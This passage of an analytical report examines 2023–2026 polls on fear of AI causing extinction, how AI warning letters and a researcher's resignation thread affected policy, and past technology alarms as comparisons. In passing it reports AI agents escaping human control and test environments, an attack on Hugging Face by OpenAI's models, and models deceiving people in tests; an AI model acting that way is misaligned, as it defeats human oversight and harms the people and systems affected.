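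In April 2023, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, twice the share among people 65 and over. Among people who often used AI tools, 63% were concerned, compared with 37% of those who never used them. This doesn't fit the idea that the fear comes from unfamiliarity, though some of the gap between these two groups may reflect age, if younger people use the tools more.

### The polls of September 2026

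Several pollsters asked about AI in the weeks around Coxon's resignation thread. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults. The other polls are CBS News' *Will AI harm humans* (2026), Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* and *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

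| Poll | Date | What people said | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | September | Concerned about AI causing the end of humanity | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives |
| Politico's poll | September | At least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity | About two thirds |
| CBS News | Published 18 September | Worried that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most |
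| YouGov | 18–21 September | AI's risks are very serious | 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents, 29% of Republicans |
| Quinnipiac | Released 30 September | Concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

Much of the 28-point gap between YouGov's 45% in the spring and Quinnipiac's 73% must come from the wording. It is easier to agree that future systems "could potentially threaten" survival than that AI will end the human race, and both of YouGov's September figures are well below 73%.

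Other answers suggest that the worry was less specific than the headlines implied. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% of respondents were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents doing so by themselves. Many people evidently distrust AI executives but still take their warning at face value. Three quarters of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, yet only 26% in the Politico poll thought those leaders were warning of extinction as a marketing stunt.

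Americans mostly wanted AI to slow down, but the share who wanted to pause or stop it depended on the options each poll offered. In the Politico poll, 48% agreed that AI was advanced enough to justify pausing development. When Quinnipiac offered four choices, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety. CBS News said its respondents wanted to slow development but not stop it.

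In Britain, YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026) asked on 10 September, two days after the thread, whether that possibility was "a realistic or unrealistic prospect". This question measures belief rather than concern, so the answers don't belong in the same series as the American ones. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported rising worry after that week's warnings. By October, though, YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* described worries centred on privacy and trust, and half of Britons were still using AI every week.

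### Whether the thread moved opinion

American concern was already rising before the thread, so the high figures that followed may not be due to it. In YouGov's series, concern rose from 37% in March 2025 to 45% around the start of April 2026. At that pace, it would have reached 48% or 49% by September without the thread, and a poll taken afterwards would have to exceed that level, rather than 45%, to be evidence of an effect. The 19-point rise among liberals is even less useful as evidence, because it is measured from 2023 to September 2026 and could have happened at any time in between.

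People also had other reasons to worry that summer, above all the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Quinnipiac mentioned recent warnings about rogue AI agents when it introduced its results. Someone who became alarmed in September may have been reacting to the agents, the resignation or both.

Quinnipiac asked a broader question before and after the thread, about whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In September, 53% of Americans thought it would, little changed from a poll released on 30 March. So the thread does not seem to have changed people's overall view of AI, whatever its effect on fears about extinction.

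The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tracked opinion more carefully over the months before. The Center interviewed the same 1,241 Americans in February and March and again in June and July. The share who expected AI to affect the country negatively went from 42% to 39.5%, a change well within the margin of error. Both times, about three quarters had heard at least a moderate amount about AI. Yet opposition to new data centres nearby rose by 12 points, so panel members could change their minds within months about something that affected them. The Center did not ask about extinction, and opinions on that may have changed differently.

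In YouGov's polls, concern stood at 46% just after the 2023 pause letter, 43% half a year after that year's extinction statement, and 36% by the end of 2024. YouGov had not asked the question before the letter, so we can't know whether the letter raised concern, but any increase it caused did not last.

A pollster could measure the next warning's effect much better by asking similar samples the same question every day. If concern jumped overnight after the news broke, and the samples were otherwise alike, the warning would be the most likely cause. Asking again three months later would show whether the change had lasted.

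### Why liberals moved and conservatives didn't

In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026 the gap had grown to 17 points, almost entirely because liberals' level of concern had changed.

The partisan split began before the thread. Travis M. reports that the research website Clearer Thinking found no significant effect of political alignment on overall concern about AI in data from October 2025. By March 2026, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans told YouGov they were concerned about technology of any kind ending the human race. The two surveys used different questions, so they show only roughly when the change happened. The size of the gap also depends on the measure. In the Politico poll, 70% of Kamala Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate chance of AI destroying humanity, but the two groups were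 equally likely to be "almost certain" of it.

The political scientist John Zaller offered an influential explanation for splits like this in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). In his account, most people have no fixed view on most subjects. They pick up arguments from the news, reject those they recognise as coming from the other side, and answer a pollster with whatever comes to mind. The people who follow politics most closely move together when leaders of both parties agree, and are the first to divide when the leaders do. Zaller showed that attentive liberals and conservatives both tended to support the Vietnam War while both parties' leaders backed it, and that attentive liberals turned against it once the leaders split.

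Opinion on climate change followed a similar course, with most of the movement in one party. The sociologists Riley Dunlap and Aaron McCright found in Gallup's polls that about half of each party believed in 1997 that global warming had already begun. By 2008 about three quarters of Democrats did, but only about two fifths of Republicans. Robert Brulle and colleagues, who combined 74 surveys from 2002 to 2010, found that signals from politicians and advocacy groups explained changes in concern much better than extreme weather or new scientific information did. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula later traced some of the Republicans' doubts to news in which Democratic politicians argued for action, which showed Republican voters that it was a Democratic cause.

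Zaller's theory fits AI reasonably well. For most of 2023 and 2024, neither party was closely identified with the subject. Then, in November 2025, David Sacks attacked the "Doomer Industrial Complex", and the White House later made similar complaints, while Bernie Sanders became the best-known politician calling for a pause. A conservative who followed politics could have concluded that fear of extinction was the other side's view. But Steve Bannon and Ted Cruz had voiced alarm too, which may be why conservative concern stayed level when the theory might have predicted a fall.

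Another possible explanation is that liberals may trust AI less when a president they oppose is in charge of it. In Annenberg's summer survey, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. If that explanation is right, liberal concern could fall again under a Democratic president even if AI had not changed. Zaller's theory predicts more specifically that the gap should be widest among people who follow politics closely. Pollsters could check this by adding a question about attention to the news.

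The Engagious focus groups hint at what persuades conservatives. In the July round, participants heard that they should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not, even though Musk was not a liberal figure. For August, Engagious replaced the three names with an account of the Hugging Face attack, which most participants had never heard of. Future dangers then stopped sounding like scaremongering, and many participants were horrified. This evidence is only suggestive, because focus groups are small and the script had changed in other ways too. Participants in the July round supported all six proposed safety rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

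## What the warnings changed in policy

The best-known demand in any AI letter, the March 2023 call to pause training, failed. No AI company is known to have paused training because of the letter, and no government imposed a moratorium. The letter may still have influenced governments in ways it didn't ask for, but that is harder to establish.

### What the companies did instead of pausing

In April 2023, Sam Altman told an audience at MIT that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time, but he didn't present this as a response to the letter. Google announced in May that it was training its next model, Gemini. Elon Musk, the letter's most famous signatory, had set up an AI company, xAI, the month the letter came out, and xAI released a chatbot that November.

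In July seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would test models before release, share information about risks and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. OpenAI also promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a new team working on the control of superintelligence, then disbanded the team within a year. In September Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if their abilities advanced faster than its safety measures. A pause would therefore depend on a condition instead of a date, and Anthropic itself would judge whether the condition was met. Bernie Sanders later quoted the promise in a press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, and complained that no company had taken meaningful steps to back up such words.

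In Analytics India Magazine's *No, the Infamous 6-Month AI Pause Letter Wasn't a Failure*, Dan Hendrycks blamed competition between AI companies and concluded that "we can't get them to voluntarily pause". He suggested building a "pause button" for use if AI became much more dangerous. Three years later, employees of AI companies asked the US government for something similar.

### Claims of a wider success

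Some signatories say the pause was never the real aim. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, told Analytics India Magazine that the letter had put the risk "on the public agenda" and that it specified six months only "for concreteness". Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* credited the letter with making it normal to express deep fears about AI, and pointed to the White House promises and to regulators from Europe to China hurrying to finish rules. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute told Axios that those promises were "not nearly up to the task", but that he was "pretty hopeful" about Britain's coming AI summit. Reid Hoffman, who co-founded the AI company Inflection, thought the organisers had lost the trust of AI developers, whose help they would need.

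A week later, Bicheno (2023) suggested in *AI open letter has already achieved its likely real aim* that the letter had moved governments to act. President Biden had just met his science advisers to discuss AI, and Canada's privacy commissioner had opened an investigation into OpenAI. This is weak evidence, because Biden's advisers met regularly anyway and the commissioner was responding to a complaint that OpenAI had used personal data without consent.

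### Kingdon's three streams

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the standard account of how governments take up an issue in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based on 247 interviews with people in and around the US government. He described three streams that develop mostly separately. In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as a problem, often after a disaster. In the policy stream, specialists work out proposals, many of them years before officials see a problem they could solve. The politics stream consists of elections, the national mood and pressure from organised groups. When the three come together, a "policy window" opens, and people who have been promoting a proposal get a brief chance to have it adopted.

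Kingdon's interviewees described the media as important in only about a quarter of the interviews, far less often than researchers or interest groups. A letter may therefore influence policy more through what its organisers do next than through the coverage it receives. For example, the Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

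### What officials cited

The most direct official reply to the pause letter was an open letter published on 17 April 2023 by twelve members of the European Parliament, including the two leading its work on the EU's AI Act. They disagreed with some of the institute's more alarming statements but accepted its core message. They also called for a world summit on AI and promised rules for very powerful systems. The final Act contains such rules. However, the EU's national governments had already proposed covering general-purpose AI in December 2022, so the pause letter probably sped up or strengthened an existing plan.

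US senators asked Altman about a six-month moratorium when he testified on 16 May. In July they heard from Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had both signed the letter, but Congress passed no law in response.

Britain provides the best evidence that the extinction statement affected policy. Just after its release, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said people would be concerned by reports that AI posed existential risks, and assured them that the government was looking at this "very carefully". On 7 June he announced a summit on AI safety. In a speech on 26 October, a week before the summit, he quoted the statement in full, as Ursula von der Leyen had done in September. The 28 countries at the summit, including the United States and China, signed a declaration warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models.

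Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations and share the results of their safety tests. It did not mention either letter. The Future of Life Institute had suggested a threshold based on computation, but so had other researchers. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that fake images and cloned voices had impressed and alarmed the president, and that a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as the villain had given him more to worry about.

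### Whether ChatGPT would have been enough

Governments might have done all this without the letters. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users by the end of January 2023, and GPT-4 came out in mid-March. Much of the work on regulation had started earlier. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the White House published a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" in October 2022. The British government announced a taskforce on large AI models on 13 March 2023, the day before GPT-4's release. China's internet regulator published draft rules for chatbots on 11 April, almost certainly too soon for the pause letter to have prompted them.

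The new products explain why governments were busy with AI in 2023, but they don't explain as well why some governments began to talk about extinction. On 29 March, the day the press reported the pause letter, Britain published a policy paper that proposed light regulation and no new law for the time being. Ten weeks later Sunak announced his summit, though no company had released a model clearly better than GPT-4 in the meantime. Officials had written most of the paper before GPT-4 came out, so part of the change may have been a delayed reaction to that model.

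Sunak had also met Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei on 24 May, six days before the Center released the sentence they had signed. The government's account of that meeting already mentioned "existential threats". The sentence may have given Sunak public support for something he had decided to do after private conversations with some of its signatories.

*Setting the AI Agenda* gives preliminary evidence that academics rather than politicians led the Swedish debate. This fits the idea that politicians got their understanding of the problem from experts, though opinion pages are a poor guide to what ministers read.

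More capable AI did not automatically bring more regulation, either. Models were much better by early 2025, yet Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January, his first day back in office. Three weeks later his vice-president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety. In Kingdon's terms, the politics had changed and the policy window had closed. In 2023, the letters probably did more to change how governments described the problem than to make them act on AI at all.

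### Two earlier appeals by scientists

Scientists have successfully asked for a pause before. In July 1974 eleven biologists, led by Paul Berg, published a letter in *Science* about recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. They feared, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. They asked colleagues around the world to put off two specific kinds of experiment until somebody had assessed the hazards, and proposed an international meeting for early 1975. As far as anyone knows, everybody complied. Participants at the meeting, held that February at Asilomar in California, replaced the moratorium with safety precautions. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in 1976.

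Eleven people signed the manifesto that the philosopher Bertrand Russell released in July 1955, including Albert Einstein, who signed it days before his death. They warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might put an end to the human race and urged governments to settle their disputes peacefully. The world's stock of nuclear weapons then grew from a few thousand to about 70,000 by 1986. But the manifesto led to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War began meeting in 1957. They discussed ways to verify a ban on nuclear tests years before the partial ban of 1963, though it is hard to say how much their talks contributed to it.

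The signatories of 1955 were far more famous than those of 1974, so fame does not explain why the biologists succeeded. Their circumstances were better in at least four ways:

| Condition | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Few laboratories could do the work | Yes | Partly: few companies train the most advanced models, but they compete across borders |
| Signatories did the work themselves | Yes: Berg had already put off an experiment of his own | Mostly not in March 2023, but yes in July 2026 |
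| Public funders had power over researchers | Yes, especially the NIH | No: private investors pay for most of it |
| The pause was short and clearly defined | Yes: two kinds of experiment, with a meeting planned within months | Short but vague in March 2023, open-ended in October 2025 |

The employees' letter of July 2026 came closest to the biologists' position because its signatories build the AI systems themselves, but they did not offer to stop work. A biologist who waited seven months in 1974 risked little more than being second to publish, since nobody was yet selling products made with the technique. An AI company that waits could lose customers and investors.

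Governments would therefore have to impose a pause on AI and trust one another to keep to it, as with nuclear weapons. This makes Pugwash the more realistic model. Its scientists could not stop the arms race, but they could work on verification before governments were ready to use it. Two cases can't establish which conditions are essential, though.

### The bills of 2026

The best-documented link between AI letters and an American bill is in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* of 25 March 2026. In the bill's findings, Sanders quoted both of the Future of Life Institute's demands, for a pause and for a prohibition on superintelligence. The bill would stop companies from building or upgrading large AI data centres until Congress passes legislation to protect workers, the environment and "the future of humanity". It does not mention the one-sentence extinction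 statement, perhaps because that statement contains no demand that would help justify a moratorium.

Sanders quoted the letters, in one case three years later, but the quotations don't show that he got the idea for the bill from them, and six of the ten warnings at the start of the findings are about jobs. The Associated Press' *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) called the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber.

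Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their second bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on 3 September. That was five days before Jacob Coxon's resignation thread, so the thread did not cause it. In their announcement, they cited AI agents that had escaped human control and the companies' promises to stop if necessary, but no open letter.

The thread may have helped them find support. When they unveiled the bill on 23 September, several employees of AI companies endorsed it, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, wrote that on the current path an existential catastrophe was the "most likely outcome".

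Congress's first response to the thread fits Kingdon's account well. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that dozens of members called for urgent action within three days. Many already had proposals. Ted Lieu, for instance, promoted his bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems, and Sanders promoted his ban. But the Republican leaders who controlled Congress showed no urgency, and the House was due to sit for only four more days before the November election. One senior Democrat said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility.

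The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) went further, claiming that the thread had united the senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune behind a bill on safety testing. The claim needs better evidence, because Solender mentions no such bill, and neither does Cappelletti, who wrote eleven days later that lawmakers had struggled to agree even on much milder rules.

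The thread's best-documented official result was in local government. Julie Menin, the speaker of New York's city council, asked Coxon to testify on 5 October about a package of AI bills, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Menin's own bill would give whistleblowers a share of any fines resulting from their reports. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to appear only after Menin's office warned that the council could subpoena them. A city can require outside checks on AI systems offered there, but it can't stop companies from training models elsewhere.

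### The midterm elections

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in November 2026. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* credited this partly to growing anxiety about AI and technology, whereas GZERO Media's *Three takeaways from the US midterm elections* (2026) attributed it to living costs, the war in Iran and Trump's deportations. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI had decided people's votes only in certain local races and ballot measures. Voters passed more than 30 measures to restrict data centres, but these are poor evidence that voters feared extinction, because people can object to a data centre's power use or location.

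It is easier to argue that the September warnings changed what politicians talked about. In the weeks after the thread, possible presidential candidates rushed out AI plans, and Newsom signed an order to speed up a California law on independent oversight of AI companies. Sanders told Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, that "candidates have got to start talking about it now". But the evidence for this link is mostly timing, and the agents' escapes that summer gave the same politicians another reason to act.

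The election, whatever decided it, may do more for AI law than any letter has. Several Democrats had told Solender that they would take up AI in 2027 if they won, and Hashim now considers strong legislation much more likely. Revell (2026) pointed out in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that Trump can still veto such legislation.

### Calls for shared rules

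Three international appeals followed in November, but they seem linked to the letters and the thread only by timing. On 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, while the United States, China, Google and Meta did not.

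Two weeks later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a global framework on AI risks within a year, according to Al Jazeera. Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that technology executives had urged the UN to act in September. These executives may have influenced Guterres more than any open letter did. On 30 November Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, asked nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain would seek a "Manchester Compact" on the subject when it chairs the G20 in 2027.

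The Paris Call resembles the October letter from 400 scientists in one respect. It calls for sharing alerts, and the scientists had asked for a register of serious security incidents. But after a summer of such incidents, officials could easily have thought of sharing alerts themselves.

### Whether alarm makes bad law

Some politicians think the warnings do harm. In October the Republican senator Bernie Moreno accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" and of making "panic-inducing" comments, according to *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei* (Stan, 2026). Frightened lawmakers may write rules that are too broad or that miss the danger that worries them.

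Critics have good reason to object to how the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act defines what it bans. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include AI that can "match or exceed" human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Some existing models arguably do that already, and the magazine Reason complained that the ban would criminalise today's AI. The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to deceive humans, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Researchers have already caught current models deceiving people in tests. Because the penalties run up to 20 years in prison, developers would need a much clearer definition of what is banned.

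The data centre bill would ban exports of AI chips for data centres to any country without comparable laws, which would probably include most of America's allies. Yet companies could keep training more dangerous models in their existing data centres.

Even some people who worry about superintelligence have doubts. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking the risk seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary".

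Supporters can answer that a bill with little chance of passing is an opening position that lawmakers can narrow later. California did something similar after Newsom objected that SB 1047 singled out the largest models without considering how risky their uses were. A year later, he signed a narrower law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

Caution can also produce laws that are too weak. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their ban, two other members of the House introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal agency publish guidelines for deploying AI agents safely. Common Dreams noted that the guidelines would be voluntary, so a reckless company could ignore them.

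The recombinant DNA scare led to a moderate law in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In July 1976 the city council, alarmed by Harvard's plans for a new laboratory, halted the riskier experiments for three months, and it later extended the halt. The city convened a panel of residents, most of them not scientists, who questioned experts for months and recommended letting the research go ahead with a few extra precautions. The council made this law in February 1977, and Cambridge went on to become one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. The council had set itself a deadline for deciding what came next, whereas the data centre moratorium would last until Congress passed legislation that met the bill's conditions and expressly ended it.

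## Earlier alarms about technology, and whether spread tracks danger

The epidemic that councillors in Cambridge, Massachusetts, feared in 1976 never came, and critics of the AI warnings expect that AI will not cause extinction either. Within two months of Coxon's thread, *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* (Lind, 2026) had compared the alarm to the pandemic, and *The A.I. scare is the new Y2K, a new perspective* (Smith, 2026) had compared it to the fear that computers would fail on 1 January 2000. *Don't panic! It's always been like this!* (Kitson, 2026) cited newspapers from the 1940s that called the first electronic computers "the controlled monster" and warned that they might become "the monster in control".

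Warnings about real dangers have also spread through frightening stories, campaigners and headlines. A warning that spreads like an earlier false alarm is therefore not probably false for that reason, though such comparisons suggest it is. A reliable test based on spread would be useful because anyone could apply it, including the many people who can't check an argument about superintelligence.

### Three accounts of how alarm grows

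In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein start from the availability heuristic, which is people's tendency to think something is more likely when they can easily recall examples. A striking event gets people talking about a danger. The talk makes the danger easier to recall, so it seems more probable, and more people talk about it. Some join in because others seem convinced, as in an information cascade, and some hide their doubts to avoid disapproval, so the claim looks more settled than it is.

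Kuran and Sunstein call people who deliberately set off such cascades "availability entrepreneurs". They may be activists, officials, journalists or companies. Businesses that want limits on lawsuits, for example, publicise the largest damages awards they can find. But the same process can do good by drawing attention to a neglected problem, and Kuran and Sunstein cite the struggle for black civil rights as an example.

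Even when a belief has clearly spread through a cascade, people may disagree about whether it was wrong. Kuran and Sunstein's first example of a costly error is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, built around a chemical dump. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner's review for the European Environment Agency, lists Love Canal as a real risk.

In the early 1980s, the sociologist Allan Mazur proposed that public opposition to a disputed technology grows when the media cover it more, even if the coverage is balanced or favourable. An argument between experts may suggest to readers that there is something to worry about. Gutteling (2005) explains in *Mazur's hypothesis on technology controversy and media* that Mazur relied on indirect signs of opposition, such as the size of demonstrations and the number of threatening letters. Gutteling tested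 the hypothesis on biotechnology, using data on both media content and public reactions, and found no support for it. Even if Mazur was right, growing opposition would not show that a technology is dangerous, because heavy coverage would turn people against a safe one too.

In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), the psychologist Amy Orben describes a longer pattern with four stages. People become worried about a new technology, usually because of its effects on children. Politicians take up the worry and ask scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from scratch because they have no theory to carry over from the last technology. Before they have learned enough to guide policy, people start worrying about a newer technology.

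Radio is one of her examples. Americans owned 6,000 radios in 1922 and 44 million by 1940. In 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the hundreds of children she studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film. Similar fears followed about comic books, television, video games and social media. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous*, a study of such beliefs, found that personal experience with a technology makes people less likely to think it corrupts the young.

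The fear of extinction from AI only partly fits this pattern. It isn't mainly about children, and YouGov found it more common among frequent users of AI tools. Orben's account of slow research fits better, but slow research can hide a real danger as well as prolong a false alarm. She cites David Collingridge's warning that by the time a technology's harms become clear, the technology may be too well established to control easily. More recently, according to the University of Cambridge, Orben and J. Nathan Matias have argued that technology companies use the lack of firm evidence to resist regulation. If a company obstructs research, they want governments to start testing safeguards on the basis of weaker evidence.

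### Grey goo and Frankenfood

In April 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published an essay in Wired called "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He feared that robots, engineered organisms and tiny machines might copy themselves beyond anyone's control, and proposed giving up some lines of research. Joy took the idea of the tiny machines from a 1986 book by the engineer Eric Drexler, which described how runaway copies might consume all life on Earth and turn it into "grey goo".

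Joy's essay caused a stir among technologists, but the British press took up the possible dangers of nanotechnology mainly in 2003. That January the ETC Group, a Canadian campaign organisation, called for a moratorium on part of the field, and in April newspapers reported that Prince Charles had read its work and was worried. The headlines were about grey goo. The government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to investigate. In July 2004 they reported that they had seen no evidence that self-replicating machines were likely in the foreseeable future, and turned to the possible harm from inhaling very small particles. Charles wrote that month that he had never used the expression "grey goo", which Drexler regretted using.

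More than two decades later, nobody has built such a machine. The alarm about grey goo looks false so far, though it helped draw attention to a more realistic hazard. It also spread less widely than the headlines suggest, since only 29% of people in a British survey for the two academies had heard of nanotechnology.

Warnings about genetically modified food reached many more people. Paul Lewis, an American professor of English, coined the word "Frankenfood" in a 1992 letter to the New York Times. In Britain the alarm grew after August 1998, when Arpad Pusztai, a scientist at the Rowett Research Institute in Aberdeen, said on television that rats fed modified potatoes had grown poorly and suffered immune damage. The institute suspended him. The following February a group of scientists publicly backed him, newspapers covered the story heavily for weeks, and supermarkets began removing modified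 ingredients from their own-brand products. The Royal Society then found that his experiments were too flawed to support his conclusion. The European Union approved no new modified crops for about six years.

In 2016 the US National Academies reviewed some 900 studies and found no good evidence that the genetically modified crops on sale were riskier to eat than conventional ones. But they also found that herbicide-resistant weeds had become a serious problem for farmers. So the evidence counts against the most frightening claim, that the crops harm people's health, but not against every objection to them.

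Before that review, Hansen and Tickner classed modified organisms as a case in which "the jury is still out". They warn against treating a lack of evidence of harm as evidence of safety. To show how high the standard of proof can be, they note that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had at the time put only one substance in its category "probably not carcinogenic to humans".

Avoiding a technology can also be dangerous. In 2002 Zambia refused genetically modified maize as food aid during a severe shortage, partly on health grounds. This illustrates Sunstein's (2005) argument in *Precautions against What?* that every precaution creates its own hazards, and that people tend to notice whichever hazard comes to mind most easily.

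### Why prevented harm looks like a false alarm

The warning about the ozone layer was right. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a paper on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators. They argued that the gases would drift into the stratosphere, where sunlight would split them and release chlorine that would destroy ozone. Ozone protects people from radiation that causes skin cancer. Few people noticed the paper until they spoke to reporters at a conference that September. Manufacturers called the theory unproven, but many Americans stopped buying CFC sprays, and the United States banned most of them in 1978.

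In May 1985 three British scientists reported that springtime ozone over one of their Antarctic stations had fallen by more than a third. In the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, governments agreed to cut production of ozone-depleting gases, and they later tightened the limits. An international scientific assessment in 2023 projected that the ozone layer would recover over most of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica by about 2066. In a 2009 simulation of a world without the controls, two thirds of the ozone was gone by 2065.

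Mazur writes in *True Warnings and False Alarms* that scientists now broadly agree that CFCs destroy ozone. Yet Hansen and Tickner include the warning about CFCs in their list of alleged false alarms, because a 1994 book had dismissed it.

If people act on a warning and nothing terrible happens, either the action worked or the danger was never there, and the outcome alone isn't enough to tell which. That takes evidence of what would have happened without the action. For ozone, that evidence is good because scientists measured the chlorine and the damage, and then saw the chlorine decline after the controls took effect.

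The year 2000 bug is a harder case. To save memory, programmers had stored years as two digits, so many systems would read 2000 as 1900. A bank's computer might then calculate that a customer born in 1970 was minus 70 years old. Programmers had known about the problem for decades, but it became much better known after Peter de Jager, a computer consultant, published "Doomsday 2000" in the trade magazine Computerworld in September 1993. Other consultants, auditors and governments repeated the warning, and some newspapers said planes might fall from the sky. By common estimates, the world spent at least $300 billion on repairs.

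Almost nothing happened on the night, but there were some real failures. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of more than 150 pregnant women and sent them wrong results about the risk of Down's syndrome.

The programmers who fixed the Y2K bug say their repairs are the reason so little went wrong. The economist John Quiggin objected that countries that had started late and spent little, such as Italy and Russia, got through almost as smoothly. That comparison is useful because those countries mostly didn't act, but they often relied less on computers and could use software that suppliers elsewhere had already fixed. The fault was certainly real, since engineers found it in many programs. But the predictions of collapse were probably exaggerated and some of the money was probably wasted, so it makes little sense to count the whole episode as either a true warning or a false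 one.

### What the volume of coverage reveals

Mazur also carried out the most direct test of whether warnings that spread more widely are more likely to be right. He took 31 American controversies from 1948 to 1971 about the health risks of technology, and used decades of later research to judge which warnings were valid. The cases include thalidomide, asbestos and the flavouring MSG, according to Resources for the Future's *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?*. A review of his book, Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, reports that 18 of the 31 warnings were valid. Warnings that journalists or their sources had made special efforts to promote were no more or less likely to be valid than the rest.

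On those figures, a reader who knew nothing else about a warning would give it an 18 in 31 (58%) chance of being valid. If valid and invalid warnings are equally likely to get heavy promotion, learning that a warning was heavily promoted should not change that estimate.

The source and timing of a warning were more useful clues. Warnings were more often valid if the news came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than from a government official or a campaign group, and if no other health scares were already in the news. But Mazur studied only 31 cases, all from one country and about one kind of danger.

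Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962), which warned about pesticides, had neither of the marks of a valid warning. Carson was a writer, not a researcher at an institution, and her first instalment came out within weeks of front-page news about thalidomide. Magazine articles on pesticides rose from about seven a year to more than 30. Mazur (1996), in *Why Do We Worry about Trace Poisons?*, judges that Carson was right about the flagrant overuse of pesticides and the harm to wildlife, but wrong that synthetic chemicals were causing an epidemic of cancer.

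Two protest movements of the 1950s show that the style of a warning can reveal little about whether the danger is real. The American left campaigned against radioactive fallout from nuclear tests, and parts of the right campaigned against adding fluoride to drinking water. Both movements warned of invisible poisons that would build up in the body and cause cancer, and both blamed misguided leaders. Mazur found their language often "virtually interchangable" (his spelling). Fallout was a real hazard, while later research mostly supported the view that fluoride was safe at the recommended dose. Mazur adds that fluoride's opponents had a reasonable case at first, because health officials had promoted it on thin evidence.

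The AI letters are a mixed case by Mazur's standards. Eminent researchers signed them, but campaign groups organised most of them, and a signature isn't a research finding. Coxon's thread also appeared in a summer already full of alarming news about AI. The reports on AI agents that escaped their test environments come closer to ordinary research, but they support a much smaller claim than extinction.

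### The charge of panic

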